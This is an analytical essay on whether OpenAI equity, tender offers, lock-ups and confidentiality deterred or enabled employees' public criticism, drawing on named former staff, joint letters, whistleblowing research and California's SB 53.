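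The sceptical reading is more plausible for Saunders's interviews, because he spoke after OpenAI had announced its new policy. He still had to trust OpenAI to keep its promise, though its earlier conduct had given him little reason to. His testimony tested that promise more than his first interviews did, because few statements could damage an AI company more than a former employee's account of how staff could have stolen its models.

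### Reputation, money and work at rivals

Kokotajlo became much better known after he refused to sign. TIME profiled him in September 2024 for choosing his "freedom to speak up" over financial gain. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published the widely read forecast *AI 2027* in April 2025. His reputation for putting honesty before money must have helped him with readers, and probably with donors.

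Some of these benefits were foreseeable. In the online discussion of Kokotajlo's refusal, one commenter argued that people who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI developer should not hold leadership positions in AI safety. Another partly disagreed, but thought secret non-disparagement agreements should count against people in some roles. If Kokotajlo knew colleagues held such views, he had a professional reason to refuse. Even so, a chance of future recognition was a poor substitute for $1.7 million, especially for someone nervous about publicity. He could have signed and still had a respectable career in AI safety, as Barnes did.

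The case for self-interest is strongest with Aschenbrenner. By October 2025 he was running a $1.5 billion hedge fund and had influence in both Silicon Valley and Washington, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into* (Goldman, 2025). Most of that money belongs to other people, but a management fee of 1%, for example, would bring in $15 million a year, more than twice what the equity he declined would be worth today.

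He built that position on a widely read essay about the approach of AGI, and in interviews he spoke freely about OpenAI's security. An agreement not to criticise the company could have made both much harder. If he already planned such a career when he refused to sign, refusing served both his financial interest and his stated principle. But he could hardly have known in the spring of 2024 that investors would trust him with so much money. His later success suggests that he benefited financially from speaking freely, but it is much weaker evidence that he expected to.

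Leaving OpenAI to work at a rival can be profitable, but that doesn't explain why anyone would also criticise the company. Fortune noted that Sutskever left to start his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and that another co-founder, John Schulman, joined Anthropic. Neither man publicly attacked OpenAI when he left, and Sutskever's farewell message expressed confidence that the company would build safe AGI.

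Leike fits this reading better, since he joined Anthropic within weeks of publicly criticizing OpenAI. Anthropic presents itself as the more careful company on safety and may have welcomed his criticism. But he had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, so he could almost certainly have found a job at Anthropic without it.

### What did they say with their freedom?

The journalist Casey Newton raised a different doubt in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, about an open letter published in June 2024 by a group that included Kokotajlo and Saunders. Newton observed that the group's members called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. One might have expected more detail if they had risked so much to speak.

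Kokotajlo did make one specific allegation that month. He said that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesperson disputed this in the same story and said the tests had used no OpenAI models. In August, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months.

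Confidentiality explains some of the vagueness. Kokotajlo had refused to make a new promise of silence, but he was still bound by the one he made when he joined. Hilton pointed out that an employee who discovered that OpenAI had broken a safety commitment might have nobody to tell except the company.

Newton's criticism became less convincing in September, when Saunders gave the Senate the most concrete account of the three. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Aschenbrenner had warned of such thefts inside the company, and says the warning contributed to his dismissal.

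## Does equity explain who spoke out and who stayed silent?

Equity probably explains some of the silence among OpenAI's current staff, but it doesn't predict well who spoke out. Nearly everyone at the company holds equity, while many of the named critics worked on safety or policy. Leaving also seems to matter more than owning vested stock, since some former employees have criticised OpenAI under their own names while much of their savings was still invested in it.

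### Five joint statements

Thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They asked AI companies to let staff publicly raise concerns about risk, and not to punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".

Two groups opposed the conversion in April 2025. Twelve former employees asked the court for permission to file a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Judge Gonzalez Rogers later refused the request. Six days after they asked, ten former employees joined academics and campaigners in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), a letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's plan.

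Two much larger staff letters followed in 2026. Early in the year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In July, employees of several AI companies called for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the signer list from 28 July.

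| Statement | Subject | Current OpenAI staff | Former OpenAI staff | Signers known to have disclosed OpenAI equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Safety and the freedom to discuss it | 4, all anonymous | 7 (5 named, 2 anonymous) | Kokotajlo, Saunders |
| Brief in Musk's case, April 2025 | The conversion | None | 12, all named | Kokotajlo, Markov, Saunders |
| *Not for Private Gain*, April 2025 | The conversion | None | 10, all named | Kokotajlo |
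| "We Will Not Be Divided", early 2026 | Military use of AI | Some of nearly 1,000 signers | – | None known |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The pace of AI development | 330 (about 272 named, 58 anonymous) | Several, now at other companies | None known among current staff |

The three disclosures are self-reported, from interviews and online posts. The July count is from the letter's first day, when it had 1,134 signers across all companies. By September, Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 1,300.

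The three earlier statements carry 27 named signatures from 18 former OpenAI employees. Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo signed all three. Goldman noted that most of the twelve people who signed the brief had job titles in AI safety, alignment or policy. OpenAI also gives equity to engineers, product managers and sales staff, but few of them are among these critics. A person's job is therefore a much better predictor of whether they spoke out than equity ownership.

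The size of a person's holding might still matter, but outsiders can't test that because only three of the 18 have described theirs. Their known dates of employment suggest that several had a lot to lose. *Not for Private Gain* lists Hilton at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, Gretchen Krueger, Ryan Lowe and Girish Sastry from 2019 to 2024, and Steven Adler from 2020 to 2024. If they received ordinary grants on joining, when OpenAI was worth very little by today's standards, all or nearly all of those units would have vested. They may since have sold most of them. Page Hedley left in 2018, before OpenAI announced its for-profit company, and may never have owned any units.

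### Criticism of the conversion

An equity holder who opposed the conversion was usually arguing against her financial interest. If the critics had stopped it, the profit cap would have stayed on her units and OpenAI might have struggled to raise money. Warning about safety can also lower the share price, by encouraging regulation or driving away customers, but it does not involve asking anyone to limit what shareholders may earn.

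Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the brief, told Goldman that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won, because a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity. In a declaration filed with the brief, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" and described the company's charter as "a smoke screen" for recruiting idealistic people.

Markov's other interests make his motives harder to judge. By then he worked at Anthropic, which might benefit from a setback at OpenAI, and he may own equity there too. In its reply to the brief, OpenAI noted that some of the signers now worked at Anthropic, itself a public benefit corporation. But Markov could have stayed silent without putting his new job at risk, and he instead publicly supported a case that could have reduced his savings.

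The twelve former employees who supported Musk's case told the court that their interest was in OpenAI's mission and the structure "that they helped shape during their employment", according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*. *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general to find out whether any OpenAI director would receive equity, but did not state its signers' own holdings. Disclosing them would probably have helped the signers, since any who still held units were asking regulators to limit their own gains.

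No current employee signed either statement. Some may have feared losing money, or losing their jobs if they joined a public filing against their employer. Many may also have wanted the conversion. OpenAI argued in court that rivals' ordinary stock attracted "current and prospective employees who want a stake in the enterprise".

The people most likely to object had often left by April 2025. The Decoder reported that, according to the brief's signers, OpenAI had used its nonprofit control to recruit people worried about safety, and some had turned down Google or Anthropic because of it. People who joined for that reason had less incentive to stay as OpenAI prepared to change that control. The remaining staff were therefore probably more favourable to the conversion than those OpenAI had originally hired, whatever their equity was worth.

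### Why 272 current employees signed by name in July 2026

No current OpenAI employee signed *A Right to Warn* by name in June 2024, but about 272 signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name two years later. OpenAI's valuation had risen roughly tenfold since early 2024, so if valuable equity were enough to keep employees quiet, the number of named signers would not be expected to rise.

But the July letter was much easier to sign. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown now or criticise OpenAI. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, both signed, so other employees risked very little by adding their names. OpenAI then endorsed the idea (thezvi,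 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Some signers went further in their comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon "urgently want" an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Jasmine Wang, also at OpenAI, worried about a race on AI research "unless we change companies' default incentives". An indefinite ban could destroy much of the value of OpenAI's stock. These employees presumably own some of it, but they still discussed such measures in public. However, they were criticising the race between companies, and no commenter accused OpenAI's leaders of breaking a promise, as Markov had.

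About 18% of OpenAI's signers stayed anonymous even though their employer supported the letter. About a third of Google's signers also stayed anonymous. Google's staff can sell their vested shares on the stock market, so being unable to sell cannot explain their caution. They may have worried about their managers, politics, or strangers online.

Thezvi quotes a rough estimate of how many people signed at each company, based on LinkedIn headcounts:

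- Anthropic: 9.8% of staff;
- OpenAI: 3.3%;
- Google DeepMind: 1.9%.

OpenAI's true share is probably higher, because the estimate assumes more than 10,000 employees and the company had roughly 4,000 in 2025. Anthropic's staff also hold very valuable stock in a private company, yet they signed at the highest rate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also signed. An employer's attitude toward a statement seems to affect the number of signatures far more than the value of its stock does.

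### How equity can deter without a clawback

OpenAI promised in 2024 never to cancel vested units. Equity can still discourage criticism in other ways, and they affect current and former staff differently:

| Pressure | How it works | Who feels it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth in one company | Bad news about OpenAI reduces most of what the holder owns | Anyone who has sold little | Selling |
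| Unvested grants | A dismissed employee loses them | Current staff | Vesting, until the next grant |
| OpenAI's control over sales | The company decides who may sell and when | Current and former staff | A stock market listing and the end of the lock-up |
| Lock-up | Holders cannot sell before the price falls | Current and former staff | Usually about six months after a listing |
| Legal costs | A confidentiality dispute can cost more than the holder has in cash | Current and former staff | Having enough cash, or free legal help |

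Unvested grants are probably the strongest of these incentives for current staff to stay silent. An employee who receives $6 million of stock over four years, about OpenAI's average of $1.5 million a year, still has $4.5 million unvested after one year. If she thinks criticising the company carries a 10% chance of dismissal, the expected cost is $450,000 before counting her salary, even if nobody threatens her. OpenAI's dismissal of several safety researchers in October 2026 may well have raised employees' estimates of that risk.

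The fall in share price caused by speaking out may cost any one person relatively little. If a former employee with $10 million of stock reveals something that lowers OpenAI's value by 1%, she loses $100,000, which many people would accept for a cause they believed in. But current and former staff together held roughly $117 billion of vested equity in early 2026, so the same news would cost them more than $1 billion. Her friends among them might find that hard to forgive, a social pressure that does not exist at an organisation whose staff own no equity.

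OpenAI's control over share sales can also discourage criticism without an explicit threat. A former employee who has never sold her shares may worry that criticizing the company could get her excluded from the next tender offer. That fear should fade if OpenAI goes years without excluding anyone.

A listing will remove this worry but create a temporary one. During the lock-up, holders can see the share price every day but can't sell, which gives them a reason to keep bad news to themselves until they can. Companies preparing to list also commonly tell staff not to discuss the business in public, because US securities law restricts promotion of the shares in that period. Some silence at OpenAI in 2026 and 2027 will therefore come from ordinary legal advice.

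Legal costs matter most to people who are rich on paper. An alumna with $5 million of stock and $50,000 in the bank cannot easily pay a lawyer to find out which facts her confidentiality agreement covers. Joint statements reduce this problem because signers can share a lawyer and are harder to single out. Lawrence Lessig, for example, filed the 2025 brief for all twelve signers.

### Andrew Ho and the stock he could not sell

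Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI on 29 July 2026 after eight months. Early the next morning he wrote on X that the frontier labs were overvalued and recommended that former colleagues sell if they were eligible for a tender offer. He thought it "somewhat implausible" that the valuation would double after an IPO but plausible that it would fall by half.

Ho told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 of vested OpenAI shares. He could not sell them until the lock-up after an IPO ended. He called them a "huge proportion" of his net worth and said he was stressed about what would happen to them. If his warning proved right and the price fell by half, he would lose about $350,000.

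He would have left with nothing under the one-year wait that OpenAI applied until April 2025. The company cut the wait to six months that April, before he joined, and dropped it in December. But he had not been there nearly long enough to take part in the sale OpenAI completed in August, so he could not follow his own advice.

Between Tuesday and Thursday, Ho gave up his job and any unvested stock, and then he spoke out. His vested holding didn't change. This fits the joint statements, where former staff use their names more readily than current staff. It suggests that employment and unvested grants deter people from speaking out more than vested stock does, though one case can't establish this. Ho may not have particularly wanted to comment earlier.

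He also had a new business to promote. His company will sell the frontier labs training data for the judgement-heavy work that he says their models still do badly. His argument that the labs have already made the easy gains supports that product, and the posts brought his day-old company a lot of attention. But he was also calling his future customers overvalued. His interests were therefore mixed, and he did not simply sacrifice money to tell the truth.

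Ho criticised OpenAI's valuation. He did not accuse the company of being unsafe or betraying its mission, and he supports building more data centres. He worried that cheap competitors force the labs to spend ever more on each new model for an advantage that soon disappears. OpenAI had less reason to resent this than an allegation about safety tests, although it was planning to go public at the time. It is not yet clear whether his forecast was right. By December OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation 47% above August's, but was struggling to raise enough.

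### What research on other companies found

The most relevant study, *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016), examines whether companies that misreport their accounts use stock options to keep ordinary employees quiet. These employees often notice when the numbers are wrong, but those who hold options lose money when the misreporting is exposed and the share price drops.

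The study found that companies accused of misreporting granted ordinary employees more options during the years of misreporting than they did in other years, and more than similar companies that were not accused. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options in those years were also less likely to face a whistleblowing allegation.

This is good evidence that equity and silence go together, but it leaves some doubt about causation. A company that inflates its profits usually has a high share price and ambitious hiring plans, and might grant more options for those reasons alone. Its employees may also be slower to suspect wrongdoing because the company appears to be thriving. The second result is harder to explain in these ways, though companies that grant options generously may also treat staff better in other respects.

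Several differences limit how far the findings apply to OpenAI. Bad news usually reduces the value of options by a larger percentage than the value of shares. If an employee can buy shares at $20 and they trade at $25, using the option earns her $5 a share. A 20% fall in the price wipes out that gain, while someone who owns the shares loses only a fifth of their value. Most OpenAI staff hold stock or, until 2025, held units that cost them nothing, so the same bad news would take a smaller fraction of their wealth. But their holdings are worth far more than those at most companies, and staff at a listed company, unlike OpenAI staff, could sell on any trading day once their options had vested.

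Call and colleagues also studied accounting violations, which are illegal. The SEC can pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the penalties in a large case, which offsets some of the loss on her equity. Someone who thinks OpenAI is moving too fast may have no violation to report and so no chance of a reward. For this reason, equity could be a stronger deterrent to speaking out at an AI company than at the companies in the study. There is no sign that OpenAI raised its stock grants to buy silence, and competition for researchers is enough to explain the increase.

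Financial rewards do appear to make employees more likely to expose fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them. In health care, where an employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, the figure was 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Luigi Zingales later signed *Not for Private Gain*.

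Whistleblowers also risk their jobs, so even employees without equity have a strong reason to stay silent. In 82% of the same study's cases with a named employee, the person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

### When money makes people speak

Money can also make criticism easier, because someone who has already sold a lot of stock can better afford to lose her job. *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tests a modest version of this idea using changes in US states' unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from being fired. When benefits rose, employees filed more complaints about workplace safety.

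If that applies to OpenAI, some of the people who sold shares in the October 2025 tender offer may have become more outspoken in the following year, but there is no public list of sellers to compare with the lists of signers. Cash may have helped some critics speak out, but it was not necessary. Many people who signed in July 2026 probably joined too recently to have sold anything, and Markov spoke in 2025 while a large part of his savings was still in OpenAI.

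Share sales can also reduce criticism. People who expect another sale next year have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and those who receive enough money may retire and lose interest. The effect of a sale could therefore depend on whether the seller has sold nearly all their shares or is waiting to sell the rest.

A large equity holding gives employees a reason to criticize anything that threatens the company's value, but also a reason to withhold criticism that would itself reduce that value. In November 2023, almost the whole staff threatened to resign, probably in part because they wanted to keep their equity from becoming worthless.

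Equity could have pushed the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* either way. A slowdown could delay OpenAI's profits. But if Ho is right that the labs spend more and more to stay just ahead of each other, an agreement that slowed all of them would let each company earn money from a model for longer before replacing it. thezvi notes that some critics dismissed the letter as a plan to protect profits, but that doesn't fit well with the fears many signers expressed, and anyone who only wanted to make money could have lobbied for something more specific. Even so, supporting a coordinated slowdown is much weaker evidence of sacrifice than asking a court to undo the conversion.

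### Why the silent cannot be counted as deterred

Only 18 former employees signed the three statements of 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI employed more than 2,000 people by the end of 2024. These numbers don't establish that equity silenced the rest, because they don't show how many of them wanted to speak.

Outsiders can't tell from the number of public critics how many others were silenced by equity and other pressures. Suppose that OpenAI has 1,000 former employees and 18 of them criticise it in public. If 2% would have done so with no money at stake, there were 20 potential critics and these pressures silenced two of them. If the share was 20%, there were 200 potential critics and these pressures silenced 182.

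People have many other reasons to say nothing:

- they agree with OpenAI, or think that its faults are no worse than those of its rivals;
- they worked on something unrelated and know nothing of public interest;
- they owe the company confidentiality, even if nobody threatens their equity;
- they fear for their careers or friendships;
- they prefer to raise concerns inside the company;
- they do not think about it much.

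Ho suspected that the last of these described most of his former colleagues. "You're going to work," he told Roytburg. "Don't think too hard about these questions." Equity may contribute to this attitude, because people dislike dwelling on doubts about a company that holds most of their savings. Employees affected this way would sincerely deny that money had kept them quiet.

Confidentiality is the explanation with the second-best direct evidence, after employment. *A Right to Warn* says that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped its signers from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies responsible. It also says that some signers feared retaliation, but not whether they feared losing equity, losing their jobs or being sued. Two of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed stayed anonymous, less than two weeks after the company withdrew its threat to vested units. Either they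 did not trust the company's promise or they were worried about something else.

Career fears are probably weaker for safety researchers than for most staff. William Saunders, Markov and Daniel Ziegler had all criticised OpenAI by name, and by July 2026 all three were working at Anthropic. A rival that values safety may welcome such people. An account manager or a data-centre engineer has no reason to expect the same reception, which might help explain why so few of them appear on the lists.

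Google DeepMind staff are paid partly in shares that they can sell on the open market. If illiquid equity were the main cause of silence, one might expect more of them than OpenAI employees to have signed *A Right to Warn*. Only two signers had worked at Google DeepMind, compared with eleven at OpenAI. The comparison is weak, though, because OpenAI staff had a particular grievance that spring and people tend to ask their own friends to sign.

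Changes in the number of signers can also mislead. Ten former OpenAI employees signed the April 2025 letter to the attorneys general, but Hedley was the only one of them to sign the follow-up in May, in which *Not For Private Gain* (2025) responded to OpenAI's revised plan. The second letter had only five signers in all, most of them lawyers, and dealt with technical points of Delaware law, so the drop from ten to one isn't necessarily a sign of intimidation.

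A better test would follow the same people over time. If equity deters them from speaking out, criticism should become more common just after large grants vest, after tender offers and, above all, when the lock-up ends after a listing. If employment matters more, criticism should increase when people resign, whatever equity they still own. Researchers could combine departure dates with a confidential survey of holdings. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so how strongly equity deters criticism remains a matter of judgement.

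### What California's whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, has reduced one of these pressures. It bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers or imposing contracts that prevent such reports.

The protection has four conditions:

- the person must be an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents;
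- she must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports;
- the report must concern a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act itself;
- she must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over her or the power to investigate or correct the problem.

A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers such as OpenAI must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made a report each month on their response, and share reports with their directors every quarter. An employee who sues successfully can recover her lawyers' fees. If she shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the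 company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

*A Right to Warn* objected that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the dangers of AI were not yet regulated. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting a safety employee report a sufficiently serious danger even if no other law forbids it. If OpenAI then dismissed her or withheld a stock grant as punishment, she would have a good claim.

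The Act does not cover most of the people or most of the criticism discussed here. It excludes employees with no responsibility for safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities. It does not protect statements to journalists or the public, and it does not clearly cover former employees. The ten former employees who signed *Not for Private Gain* wrote to the attorney general, to whom the Act does protect reports, but they had already left OpenAI and were writing about its corporate structure rather than a specific catastrophic danger.

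SB 53 also does not address losses that aren't retaliation. If an employee reports a real danger and OpenAI's share price falls as a result, her shares lose value along with everyone else's. Federal securities law offers whistleblowers rewards that can offset such a loss, but SB 53 offers none.
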